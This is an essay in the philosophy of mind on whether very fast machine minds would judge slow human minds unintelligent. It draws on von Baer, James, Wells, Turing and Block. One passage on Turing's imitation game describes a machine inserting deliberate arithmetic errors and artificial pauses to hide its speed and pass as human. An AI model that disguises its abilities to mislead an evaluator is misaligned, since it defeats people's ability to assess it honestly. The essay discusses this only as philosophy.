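# Would fast machine minds judge slow human minds unintelligent? Speed, and defining intelligence by one's own kind

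## The question and the terms it needs

The fast-mind problem is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about speed and intelligence. It supposes machines that can think whatever a human can think, but up to a million times faster, and asks whether they would regard people as intelligent, and whether they would be mistaken if they did not. More generally, people usually explain the word "intelligent" by pointing to humans doing human things at a human pace, so it is unclear what the word implies about a mind that thinks at a different pace.

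A *fast mind* does the same mental work as a human in much less wall-clock time. The *speed ratio*, k, is how many times faster one mind runs than another.

### One conversation on two clocks

A woman asks a machine, "Could you tell me whether the train to Leeds that leaves at nine stops in York?" Given enough time, the machine can work out exactly what she can; it differs only in speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review of how quickly people take in and give out information, cite 160 words a minute as a comfortable rate for an English talk. At that rate, her sixteen-word question takes six seconds to ask.

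The conversion is plain multiplication. While t seconds pass on the wall clock, the machine gets through k × t seconds' worth of thinking.

| Clock time | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spoken word (0.375 s) | 6.3 minutes | 1 hour | 4.3 days |
| A pause of one second | 16.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| The question about the train (6 s) | 1.7 hours | 16.7 hours | 69 days |
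| One minute | 16.7 hours | 6.9 days | 1.9 years |
| One hour | 42 days | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| A working day (8 hours) | 333 days | 9.1 years | 913 years |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a mind of this sort in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the blogger Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a brain closely enough to think as the brain does. At k = 10,000 the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which is the 913 years of the table rounded up. Bostrom also has a friend of the emulation drop a teacup, and the emulation watches the cup sink toward the carpet for several hours. (This is a little generous. A cup falls one metre in about 0.45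 seconds, which at k = 10,000 comes to an hour and a quarter.)

If the machine spends a week of its own time thinking about the trains to Leeds, the woman waits only 0.6 seconds at k = 1,000,000. If it spends a year, she waits about half a minute and may wonder whether the line has gone dead. The machine waits far longer for her words and receives very little information in the meantime. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person can express or absorb about 10 bits per second in deliberate behaviour, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. For a typist, they multiply two words a second by five characters a word and roughly one bit a character, which is low because English is so predictable. Speech comes out slightly higher, at 13 bits per second. At a million times human speed, the machine therefore receives about one bit of speech per day of its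 own thinking. The activities in their table range from about 5 to about 50 bits per second, so the estimate could be several times too low, but even a handful of bits a day is very little for a conversation.

A machine that hears one word every four days might not recognize a sentence as a sentence. In *Mind and Baud Rate*, the philosopher Suber (1989) considers a person in a similar position, who reads a book at one word a year. Such a reader would miss the point of the book, but Suber thinks this may reveal only the pace that human brains are used to, and nothing about understanding in general. The machine, however, could record the words, do something else in the meantime, and play the recording back at its own speed.

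Speeding up a mind does not speed up the rest of the world. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a forum post from about 2011, describes the physical effects for a mind sped up a million times. Light travels 300,000 kilometres in a second of clock time, but only 300 metres in a second of the machine's time, which is about the speed of a jetliner. A signal to a distant internet site takes a day or two of the machine's time. So even two fast minds on opposite sides of the planet could not chat at their own pace, though neither would have grounds to call the other slow.

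### Clock rate, latency, throughput and quality of thought

That last case already shows that "fast" covers more than one quantity.

*Clock rate* is the number of ticks per second of the timer that drives a computer chip. Manufacturers advertise it, but it is a poor guide to how fast a chip works. *CSE560 Performance*, a set of course slides from Washington University in St. Louis, gives the example of a Pentium III chip at 800 million ticks per second that was faster than a Pentium 4 at a billion, because the Pentium 4 did less work per tick.

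People make the same mistake when they compare machines with brains by clock speed. Synapses typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second and a graphics chip ticks about a billion times, but that doesn't mean a program on the chip thinks at least ten million times faster than a person. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post about the hardware of early 2024 or so, explains why. A language model works mainly by multiplying large tables of numbers, and one such multiplication, done efficiently, took the chip about 100 microseconds. A typical model had to do some 200 of them one after another to produce a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, which is not far from the speed at which people read. The figures are dated, but on any chip a thought takes a great many ticks, and many of them have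 to happen in sequence.

*Latency* is the time between a question or event and the response, and *throughput* is the amount of information handled per second. The Washington University slides illustrate the difference with a car that carries five people at 60 miles an hour and a bus that carries sixty at 20. A ten-mile trip takes the car 10 minutes and the bus 30, so the car's latency is a third of the bus's. But if both shuttle back and forth, the car delivers 15 people an hour and the bus 60, so the bus has four times the throughput. Language models resemble the bus because the chip can work on many users' requests side by side in the 20 milliseconds that one token takes, but this doesn't get any user an answer sooner.

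The speed ratio k compares the latency of two minds, meaning how long each takes to do the same piece of thinking. A thousand people working separately have the throughput of one person at k = 1,000, but each still needs an hour for an hour's thought. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would.

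*Quality of thought* is what a mind can work out at all, given as much time as it needs. A retired scholar who takes three weeks to answer a letter, but whose answer settles the matter, has very poor latency but high quality of thought. A quiz champion who hits the buzzer in half a second may be unable to solve her problems, however many weeks he gets. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom points out that the scientific community can do many things no individual can, but that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it, which is partly why he declines to call it an intellect. The reading guide illustrates the distinctions with baking, where a better baker may be one who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes, or bakes better ones.

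The scenario assumes that quality stays fixed while k changes. A decent reason to grant this is that a fast processor and a slow one can run the same program and do the same work, as Suber points out. If minds are like programs in this respect, a slowed mind would be just as sharp. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) traces this to the theory of computation, which counts steps but not how long each one lasts. But Suber also gives an example that counts against the assumption. Air pressure comes from the motion of molecules, so if cooling slows the molecules in a balloon, the balloon shrinks. Some things that arise from many small events depend on how fast the events happen, and nobody has shown that minds are not among them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* also reports a proposal that correct timing is part of the task some computations perform, so the same steps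 at the wrong speed would be a different process.

On the *deadline-relative* view of intelligence, which Daniel Dennett has defended, a system is intelligent only in relation to an environment whose events it can respond to in time. Someone who holds this view can accept that k doesn't affect a mind's inner workings and still think that it affects the mind's intelligence.

### Own-kind definitions, chauvinism and liberalism

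An *own-kind definition* defines a concept by similarity to the definer's own group. An example is "Intelligent means able to do what we do at our pace." If a person adopts this definition, it includes most people and excludes any mind that needs a year to finish a sentence. If a machine at k = 1,000,000 adopts the same definition, it excludes all humans, because "our pace" now means the machine's pace.

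Definitions of this type are sometimes reasonable. "Edible" ordinarily means that people can eat something, and the fact that cows eat grass doesn't make that definition wrong. François Chollet openly defends the same approach to intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary. Chollet allows that minds very unlike ours could exist and have value. But he argues that a test needs a well-defined range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to humans are the only range people can currently assess in a meaningful way.

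In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) accept that researchers who study language models have to begin from human abilities, because they have no other clear examples of thinking that uses language. But they object to turning this starting point into a requirement. If the definition of an ability includes the physical material that human abilities are made of, it rules out computers before any experiment. Similarly, if "at our pace" is part of what "intelligent" means, a fast machine can judge people unintelligent without examining any of them. Suber (1989) had a similar worry about the search for minds in unlikely places, and warned against defining the thing sought "in such a way that we never look where it might be found."

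*Chauvinism*, in Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, is the fault of a theory that wrongly denies that things have minds because they differ from us. *Liberalism* is the opposite fault of granting minds to things that have none. A theory on which only creatures with human brains feel pain would be chauvinist if some brainless creature does feel pain. A theory on which anything that cries "ouch" when struck feels pain would be liberal, because it would attribute pain to a doll with a tape recorder inside.

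Both are charges that a verdict is false, so nobody can support either one without an independent view of which things have minds. More recent pairs of terms describe faults of method, which a person can commit and still be right by luck. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish *anthropocentric* bias, which holds machines to human standards without justification, from *anthropomorphic* bias, which credits them with human qualities without justification. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) uses "Artificial Mind Blindness" for denying any psychological structure to a system because it is not biological, and "Artificial Mind Projection" for inferring an inner life from fluent behaviour alone. A fast machine that judged people unintelligent after one brief look would be biased in this sense whether or not people are intelligent, but it would be chauvinist in Block's sense only if they are.

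*Timescale bias* is the tendency to see more mind in things that move at about human speed. Suber finds it hard to imagine a consciousness whose parts exchange signals at walking pace, and asks whether the difficulty comes from the nature of slow consciousness or only from people's trouble imagining any consciousness unlike their own. A fast mind could ask itself the same question about the woman on the telephone.

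### Three questions in one

"Would fast machines call us unintelligent, and would they be right?" contains three questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. What would fast minds in fact judge? This is a prediction about psychology. The answer depends on how someone built the machines, what they care about, and whether they suffer from timescale bias or correct for it. Studies of how people and existing machines judge unfamiliar minds bear on it. A philosophical theory of intelligence does not, except so far as the machines happen to believe one.

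2. Would the judgement be correct? This depends on what people can do and on what intelligence requires. If it requires only quality of thought, then the woman on the telephone has as much of it as the machine, because the scenario says so. If it also requires answers in time, it matters whose deadlines count, and hers are very different from the machine's.

3. What does "intelligent" mean in the mouth of each side? An Englishman who says that the Super Bowl is not football and an American who says that it is can both be speaking the truth, because they use one word for two games. If the machine's word "intelligent" has "at our pace" built into it and the human word has "at our pace" built into it as well, the two sides may be in the same position. The machine would then say something true when it called people unintelligent, and people would say something true when they called themselves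 intelligent.

Any combination of answers is possible. The machines might call people intelligent when, by the correct standard, people are not. They might call people unintelligent and be wrong. Or they might call people unintelligent and be right in their own sense of the word, while humans still had no reason to stop calling themselves intelligent. The football case is easy because both sides can point to the two games and agree to use two names. With intelligence, it is less clear that there are two things to name. Someone who thinks the word refers to a single real feature of minds, which humans and machines could both be trying to describe, will say that the two sides disagree and that at least one of them is mistaken.

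## Beings that live faster or slower, 1860–1901

The idea that a mind's pace changes what it sees is much older than computers. Karl Ernst von Baer, the embryologist who discovered the mammalian egg cell, gave a detailed early version in October 1860, in an address at the opening of the Russian Entomological Society on which view of living nature is correct. He wanted entomologists to study grubs and larvae as well as handsome adult insects, because he thought of a living thing as a whole course of development. He argued that people overlook this because they use themselves as the measure of nature, and that measure is too small. He imagined changing the measure to show how much depends on it.

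### A life of a month and a life of forty minutes

Von Baer notes that feet, spans and paces come from the human body, and he has no doubt that the second does too, since an older man's pulse beats about once a second. But he says people really feel time in a shorter unit, the time they need to become aware of an impression. He puts this at a sixth of a second on average and a tenth at the least, so a person has about six moments of life in a second, and ten at most.

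Part of his evidence comes from an accident in which a carriage hit the side of a pothole and threw him into the air. He felt that nothing was holding him up, felt something soft brush his side, hoped his foot would not end up under him, and then found himself on the ground without having felt himself land. He gives the height as two and a half feet. A fall from that height takes 0.4 seconds, long enough for two to four of his moments.

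He then changes the pulse, the speed of perception and the length of life by the same factor, and leaves the rest of nature unchanged. He is careful to give his imaginary people no new senses and no deeper insight.

| Pace of life | Length of life | Day and night | The year | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million times faster | 40 to 42 minutes | Sees only a small part of one day | Has no idea of it | Both look motionless |
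| A thousand times faster | 29 days | Sees the sun rise 29 times | Knows other seasons only from old writings | Can watch a bullet fly past |
| Ordinary | 80 years | | | |
| A thousand times slower | 80,000 years | In summer, a bright minute and a dark half-minute | Feels like 8¾ hours | Plants visibly grow, and animals seem fleeting |
| A million times slower | 80 million years | Cannot tell them apart | Lasts 31½ pulse beats | Leaves and flowers come and go in about ten beats |

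(Von Baer doesn't state the last lifespan, but it follows from the others.)

The short-lived people reason sensibly but reach false conclusions. An old man of 29 days remembers a second light in the sky, which was a thin sickle when he was a child, grew round, shrank again and has now disappeared. He concludes that it is gone for good and the nights will stay dark. If he reads in old books that the ground was once white and the water hard, he may doubt it, much as von Baer's contemporaries doubted reports of ice ages. A philosopher among the forty-minute people, born at six on a summer evening, warns his grandchildren that the sun has been sinking all his life, that it will be gone in a generation or two, and that the cold will then probably wipe out the human race.

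The slow people also make mistakes. At a thousandth of the ordinary pace, they can see plants grow, but mushrooms seem to appear all at once and the sun seems to trail a fiery tail. At a millionth, a single perception takes nearly two days. They see the sun only as a glowing arc that rises and sinks with the seasons and flickers slightly. Von Baer doubts whether they would have the wit and the instruments to work out that the light comes from a ball.

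His remarks on hearing apply to the woman who asks the machine about her train. He takes the highest audible tone to have 18,000 vibrations a second. For people who live only a month, that is just 18 vibrations per beat of their own pulse, so they would hear it as a very deep note. A human voice is far lower than that tone, so even at k = 1,000 a listener with sped-up human ears would hear nothing when she spoke.

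### Does a life hold a fixed number of moments?

Von Baer ties perception to lifespan by assuming that a life contains about the same number of moments at any pace. An eighty-year life at six to ten moments a second, nights included, has between 15 and 25 billion. He stipulates the constant total for his example and hardly argues for it. The closest he comes to evidence is that a rabbit's pulse is twice as fast as a man's and an ox's nearly twice as slow. He takes it as certain that rabbits also sense and move faster, and so experience much more in an hour than oxen do. But he has no measurement of what either animal perceives, and he doesn't connect any of this to how long they live.

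The premise is hard to believe as a general rule about animals. Von Baer mentions mayflies that live only a few hours as adults, to show that very short lives are not unusual. For four hours to hold as many moments as eighty human years, a mayfly would have to perceive about 175,000 times as fast as a person. He also thinks that a lively person experiences more in an hour than a sluggish one, but he never suggests that lively people die sooner.

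A person may not have a single rate of moments to multiply by a lifespan. The measurements that the psychologist William James collected in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) differ greatly from one sense to another. The ear could distinguish two snaps of an electric spark about 0.002 seconds apart, while the eye could separate at most 20 to 30 flashes a second on the same spot. For touches on a finger, some experimenters reported a limit of 22 a second and others more than a thousand. James doubted the worth of figures that disagreed so much.

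The thought experiment still works without the premise, but quick perception and a short life then have to be treated separately. The month-long man can watch a bullet because he perceives quickly. He has never seen snow because he dies young, and an ordinary baby who lived for only 29 days in July wouldn't have seen any either. The machine in the fast-mind problem perceives quickly but needn't have a short life. It can run for decades of clock time, keep records, and see as many winters as its owner, though the wait between them would seem very long to it. So it would still see animals as motionless, but it wouldn't make the month-long man's mistakes about the moon and the sunset.

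### Lifeless is not mindless

The forty-minute man comes closest to passing judgement on slower creatures. Von Baer writes that the whole organic world would seem *leblos*, lifeless, to him, and that only his fellow humans would seem truly alive. He allows one exception, in case an animal nearby should cry out. (It can't help, because a few lines later he explains that these people couldn't hear any sound that we hear.)

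This claim is about how plants and animals would look, not about their intelligence. Von Baer also speeds up the whole human race together, so the scenario contains no slow humans. He thinks the man could still infer that animals move, as people infer the motion of the stars without seeing it. In each hour of the man's own time, a walker would advance 5 millimetres, a tenth as fast as the tip of the hour hand on an ordinary wall clock. Over the man's whole life, though, the walker would cover more than three kilometres, so a patient observer could detect the movement. Von Baer doesn't ask whether such an observer would go on to discover that the walker was thinking.

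Von Baer ranks his slow beings above his fast ones. He reasons that nature has unlimited time to work in, so a longer measure is always nearer the truth than a shorter one. A being that counted years by its pulse would see that every individual thing passes away, and that only development and the laws of nature remain. But his own examples support neither this ranking nor the opposite one, which I would expect a contemptuous fast machine to prefer. A change of pace reveals some facts and hides others. His slowest people, for example, understand that forests come and go, but they think the sun is a ring.

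Near the end of the address, von Baer tells a story about observers who miss the work of a mind, though it has nothing to do with speed. A man hears a horn in the forest and recognises a melody. A mite sitting inside the horn remembers only an earthquake and a gale. A learned spider on the outside felt vibrations and insists there was nothing else. Von Baer grants that both creatures observed correctly but says neither understood the melody. He aims the story at people who think the mind is only a play of nerve fibres. A fast machine could likewise detect the vibrations of a spoken sentence and miss its meaning, but von Baer never makes that connection.

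### James and the length of the present

In his chapter on the perception of time, James retells von Baer's thought experiment with rounder numbers. A being that notes 10,000 events in a second, where people note barely 10, might live a thousandth as long as we do and know nothing of the seasons. A slower being that gets a thousandth of our sensations in a given time would live a thousand times as long. It would see shrubs rise and fall like boiling springs, and moving animals would be as invisible to it as cannonballs are to us.

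Some of his details are wrong. He says the month-long being would find the moon "almost free from change", but a month is just long enough to see all its phases. He also says this being would infer the movements of animals rather than see them, which von Baer says only of the forty-minute people. At k = 1,000, a walking person would still appear to move at over a millimetre a second, about the pace of a snail. He says summers and winters would seem to last a quarter of an hour to the slow being, but at a thousandth of our pace a three-month season would feel like more than two hours.

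James is more cautious than von Baer about lifespan. He leaves the superhuman longevity aside, but thinks it would be rash to deny that such cases exist somewhere among animals. He quotes the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who believed that a gnat's wings beat ten or fifteen thousand times a second, that each stroke needs its own nervous action, and that the gnat probably notices each one as a man notices a quick movement of his arm. Spencer's guess was reasonable, but physiologists later found that the flight muscles of small flies contract many times for each nerve impulse, so the wingbeat doesn't show how finely a gnat divides time.

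More usefully, James describes what speeding up might do to a listener. People are directly aware of a short stretch of time, which James calls the *specious present* and puts at a few seconds to perhaps a minute. They have to recall anything earlier from memory. Suppose someone came to distinguish ten stages where he used to notice one, and the traces of each event faded ten times as fast. His present would feel as long as before and contain as many distinct events, but nine-tenths of what it used to cover would now belong to memory. Before a sentence ended, he would have to make an effort to recall how it began. James suspected that something like this happens to people who have taken hashish.

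On the same reasoning, a machine at k = 1,000,000 with a specious present of one minute would be directly aware of only 60 millionths of a second of clock time at a time. One spoken word would last more than 6,000 such presents, so the machine couldn't hear it as a word and would have to put it together from stored pieces. This would make listening difficult, but James says nothing to suggest that such a being would think less of the speaker. The difficulty also depends on the machine having a human kind of present, which its builders might not give it.

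### Wells's frozen crowd

Neither von Baer nor James lets a fast human meet a slow one. Wells (1901), in *The New Accelerator*, does. Professor Gibberne of Folkestone invents a drug that speeds up the whole body, and he and the narrator take it and climb out of the window for a walk. They live through half an hour in a second or so of clock time, which makes k somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000, though Gibberne boasts of "many thousand times". (The narrator has already worked out that a man who took it constantly would be grown up at eleven and on the way to senility by thirty, so Wells keeps something like von Baer's fixed allowance of life.)

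Outside they find a bus with its passengers stuck in mid-gesture, and then a seaside crowd as still as wax figures. They stare at the passengers, laugh, pull faces, and then feel disgusted. Up close, a smile looks like a leer. A man's wink at two ladies has lost its gaiety and shows a line of white under a drooping eyelid. The narrator feels "an irrational, an exultant sense of superior advantage." Gibberne picks up a neighbour's lapdog, which feels wooden, and throws it across the park.

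Neither man ever calls these people stupid or mindless. They can hardly think so, since they were just as slow a moment earlier, and the narrator calls his own feeling of superiority absurd and irrational. But their speed does change how the crowd strikes them and how they behave. The wink is an example, because people read a wink or a smile partly by its timing, and an observer at the wrong speed can see every detail of the face and still miss the expression. A machine that had never lived at human speed wouldn't have the narrator's memories to correct the impression, and it might conclude that the people had no minds. Wells doesn't write that story, and a story would be poor evidence about real machines.

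In *The New Accelerator*, Wells also imagines a drug with the opposite effect. Gibberne hopes to make a Retarder, which would spread a few seconds of a patient's life over many hours and so help him endure boredom or hardship. From outside, the patient would seem apathetic and as sluggish as a glacier, but nothing in the story implies that he would become less intelligent.

### The older complaint

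The complaint that people measure everything by themselves was already old by then. Around 500 BC, the Greek poet Xenophanes observed that Ethiopians give their gods snub noses and dark skin while Thracians give theirs red hair, and added that if horses could draw, their gods would look like horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the remark about horses as probably satirical. Xenophanes was writing about how people picture gods, but Montaigne discussed how they judge minds in his sixteenth-century essay *Apology for Raymond Sebond*. When he plays with his cat, he asks, who knows whether he amuses her more than she amuses him? Either of them may start the game or refuse it. He wants to know how man can see into the inner workings of animals, and "from what comparison betwixt them and us does he conclude the stupidity" he credits them with. Someone could fairly ask a fast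 machine for the same evidence about humans. Montaigne's question doesn't prove that the cat is clever, though, and a judge who uses himself as the standard may still be right.

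## The human being as yardstick, 1950–1990

Montaigne asked how a man can rank his cat's mind against his own when he can see inside only one of them. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a way around this kind of question. He thought "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about, so he replaced it with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human being. For the next forty years, philosophers argued over whether the game measures thinking or only resemblance to people. A fast machine that judged people by its own standard would face the same objection, because it might be measuring only their resemblance to itself.

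### Thirty seconds for a sum

The game starts with a man, a woman and an interrogator in a separate room. The interrogator types questions to both and tries to work out which is the woman, while she tries to help and the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the version now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

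In Turing's imitation game, typed answers hide whatever he considers irrelevant to thought, such as looks and voice. He doesn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. But the interrogator can still see how long each answer takes.

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't point out the error or say whether the witness is a machine. Forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column would give exactly this wrong answer, so it looks like a human slip. Later in the paper he explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise expose it. He doesn't say the same about pauses, but by the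 same reasoning, a machine that gave the wrong sum in a thousandth of a second would also expose itself.

For a mind at k = 1,000,000, a pause of thirty seconds lasts 347 days, and a five-minute game lasts nine and a half years. The machine would finish the sum almost at once, put in an error, and then hold the answer back for most of a year. The pause would make the machine seem like the people the interrogator is used to, but he would learn nothing from it about how well the machine thinks.

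A fast mind can pass for a slow one by waiting, but a slow mind has no similar way to seem fast. Turing argues that one digital computer can imitate any other, provided it works quickly enough, and he lets himself increase the computer's speed when he restates his main question. He didn't expect speed to be the obstacle, because parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he called a "margin of safety".

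Turing writes that a man pretending to be the machine would be "given away at once by slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic." This is very nearly the fast-mind problem, since a human being takes a test on which a machine sets the standard and fails it partly on speed. Turing doesn't suggest that the man might therefore be unable to think. He instead raises the objection that the game may be unfair to machines, which might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and he calls this objection very strong. He answers that nobody need worry about it if a machine does manage to play the game well, but this leaves open whether a machine that fails might still think.

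Turing allows an intermediary to carry the messages. If the rules also required the intermediary to deliver every answer exactly one hour after the question, a human judge would learn nothing from the pauses. The same rule would hide the slowness of a person pretending to be a fast machine, though a judge at k = 1,000,000 would wait 114 years of its own time for each reply.

Turing also answers an objection that applies well to the fast-mind problem. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine equals a brain unless it writes sonnets because of what it feels. Turing replies that, taken to the extreme, this would mean that nobody can know that anyone else thinks, and each person would believe that only they do. People avoid the argument by a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He hopes that Jefferson would extend the convention to a machine that could discuss its own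 sonnet sensibly, as a student does in an oral examination. A fast machine could extend it to people on the same terms, but it would have to wait what seemed to it a long time for each answer.

### Too many minds or too few

Turing's game tests only behaviour. By the 1970s many philosophers preferred *functionalism*, which also takes account of what happens between the question and the answer. On this view a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, might be the state that results from skin damage and causes worry and a cry of "ouch".

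Block illustrates the idea with a drinks machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime gets you a Coke, while a nickel gets you nothing and moves the machine to its second state. In the second state, a nickel gets you a Coke, and a dime gets you a Coke and a nickel back. Either coin then returns the machine to the first state. A table of these states fully describes what they do without describing what they are made of. Although nobody thinks the machine wants a dime, the simplest form of functionalism holds that a much bigger table of the same kind describes a mind.

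In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argues that theories of this sort count either too many things as having minds or too few. He imagines an artificial human body that a billion people in China operate by radio. Satellites display a letter for the system's current state, and each person has one small instruction, such as "if the letter is G and input 17 arrives, send output 191 and change the letter to M." If everyone follows instructions for an hour, the system has the same functional organisation as you. According to functionalism, it then has your mental states too, including your headache if you have one. Block thinks there is serious doubt about whether it has any mental states, and especially about whether it feels anything. If it doesn't, functionalism is what he calls liberal, meaning that it attributes mental states to things that lack them.

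Block admits that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't look likely to have feelings either. But he thinks people have two reasons to trust brains more. They know from their own case that a brain can produce feelings, and the Chinese system's designers built it to imitate someone, which already explains why it winces. A fast machine, if it had feelings, could use a version of the first reason and say it knows that circuits can produce feelings but doesn't know that brains can. It couldn't use the second, because nobody built people to imitate anything.

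Another reply is that the Chinese nation example uses far too few people. In *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), Sayan reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that an adequate simulation of a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. Nobody can picture a crowd that large, so intuitions about it are not worth much.

A functionalist could also go beyond common-sense roles and require a system to share the detailed inner mechanisms that scientific psychology finds in humans. The Chinese system might then fail to qualify. But Block supposes that we meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels and philosophy journals, and find them about as different from us as other people are. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species work very differently inside. One might, for example, store more in memory and compute less than the other. If human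 mechanisms are required, the Martians don't really enjoy our films. Block calls this "crude human chauvinism" and points out that the Martians could raise the same doubt about whether we enjoy their novels.

The functionalist could try to solve this problem with a universal psychology, which would cover every creature that has a mind. But researchers would first have to decide which creatures to include. They could start with an intuitive sample and revise it, as other sciences do, though the results would partly depend on which organisms they happened to find first. Block grants that a universal psychology would solve the problem, but he doesn't claim to know whether one is possible.

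Functionalists face the same dilemma when they specify what counts as an input or an output. If inputs and outputs have to be nerve impulses, machines can't have minds. If they have to be movements of arms and legs, an intelligent creature shaped like a snake can't have one. If they can be anything at all, a rich sheik could give the Bolivian economy a mind by manipulating it until its credits and debits matched his own mental states. Block doubts that any description is specific enough to exclude Bolivia and general enough to include everything it should. He doesn't claim to have proved this, but he thinks the burden is on functionalists to find such a description.

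Response times raise the same difficulty, though Block doesn't discuss them in this part of the argument. A theory that required an answer within a few seconds would exclude a mind that needed a week, however good its answers were, but a theory with no time limit would include a system that took a century to return a greeting.

### Time-lapse photography

Block considers the objection that the Chinese system would be too slow for anyone to talk to it or play bridge with it, because ordinary events would be over before it could detect them. To use invented figures, if the table had to go through a thousand steps for each second of your life, and each step took a citizen one second, the hour would cover 3.6 seconds of your thinking.

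Block replies that he can't see why the time scale should matter. He asks whether there is any contradiction in the idea of intelligent beings with whom we could communicate only by something like time-lapse photography. They would look almost inanimate to the naked eye, but in the films we would see them talking to one another and saying, among other things, that they can make sense of us only in greatly slowed-down films. He thinks it is "crudely behavioristic" to give time scale so much importance.

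He adds that even if the objection is right, a system of the same kind running at normal speed is still possible in the broadest sense, whether or not the laws of nature allow it, and that his argument requires only this possibility. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of a textbook by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, makes a similar argument. It grants that the process could never run fast enough and that the citizens would get bored and careless, but holds that the case still makes sense.

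In Block's time-lapse example, humans are the fast minds, and he thinks we would be wrong to dismiss the slow ones. He calls the slow beings intelligent from the start, so the example can't do much to persuade someone who doubts that slow beings could be intelligent. But the doubter still has to explain why the beings seem to hold perfectly good conversations in the films.

Block's example of the slow beings gives less support to the claim that the Chinese system is intelligent. The slow beings have each other for company and presumably manage in their own surroundings. The Chinese system has to operate a human body among humans, and it couldn't get that body across a road. Someone who holds the deadline-relative view could therefore accept the slow race as intelligent and still reject the Chinese system. People in the fast-mind problem are much more like the slow race, since they talk to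 each other and can cross roads.

### The look-up machine

Three years later, Block turned to Turing's game in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, so a dull person counts. He first complains that the judge can err in either direction. She might reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style, which would presumably include answering too quickly, or she might accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If you typed that your father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

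The problem persisted as people gained experience with computers. In a later textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes a 1991 contest at the Boston Computer Museum where five of the ten judges took a variant of ELIZA for a human. The organisers had banned trick questions. Block, one of the referees, admits that he failed to enforce the ban, but most of the judges didn't know how to ask a trick question anyway.

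In the 1981 paper, Block removes the judge and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. This view doesn't specify how soon the replies must come. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence.

Block imagines a large team of programmers who consider every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour, and store in a machine those that read as a conversation in which at least one side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time you type a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It can respond sensibly to anything you type for an hour. But Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its clever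 remarks in advance.

Nobody could build Block's machine. On his rough figures, an hour allows about a hundred sentences, with 10^15 meaningful choices for each, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the view he is attacking is supposed to capture the concept of intelligence, so even an unbuildable counterexample refutes it. In the same way, a definition of "bachelor" that allowed for married bachelors in some strange universe would be a bad definition here too.

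The machine depends on human speed. Its list of conversations is finite because people type slowly. A judge a million times faster (k = 1,000,000), with an equally fast keyboard, would get through an hour's worth of human typing in 3.6 milliseconds and reach the end of the list. Block says that the programmers could always prepare for a longer test, but by the same estimate, a full hour with the fast judge would require a list of 10^1,500,000,000 conversations.

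The Turing test also depends on pauses. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Aunt Bertha, the person the look-up machine imitates, would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. If the machine printed both answers at the same rate, the judge would notice. So every stored reply needs a list of the times, in milliseconds, at which each character appears. The machine would then pause over a sum for as long as a person who was actually adding, or a fast mind that was hiding its speed, and the judge couldn't tell from the pause which of the three she was talking to.

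### Is it chauvinist to dismiss it?

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, a view he calls *psychologism*. Because this makes intelligence depend on inner workings, it sounds like the chauvinism he had condemned, so he returns to the example of the Martians. One species might reason directly with English sentences, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logic easier to follow. He still insists that both are intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour is not intelligent, and he leaves open whether others are. He objects to the look-up machine because it works in an unintelligent way, not because it is unlike us.

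Block's position is logically consistent. You can deny that someone who copies out *Middlemarch* has written a novel without thinking that all novelists must work like George Eliot. But Block also needs a standard for "unintelligent" that doesn't come from comparison with humans, and he doesn't quite supply one.

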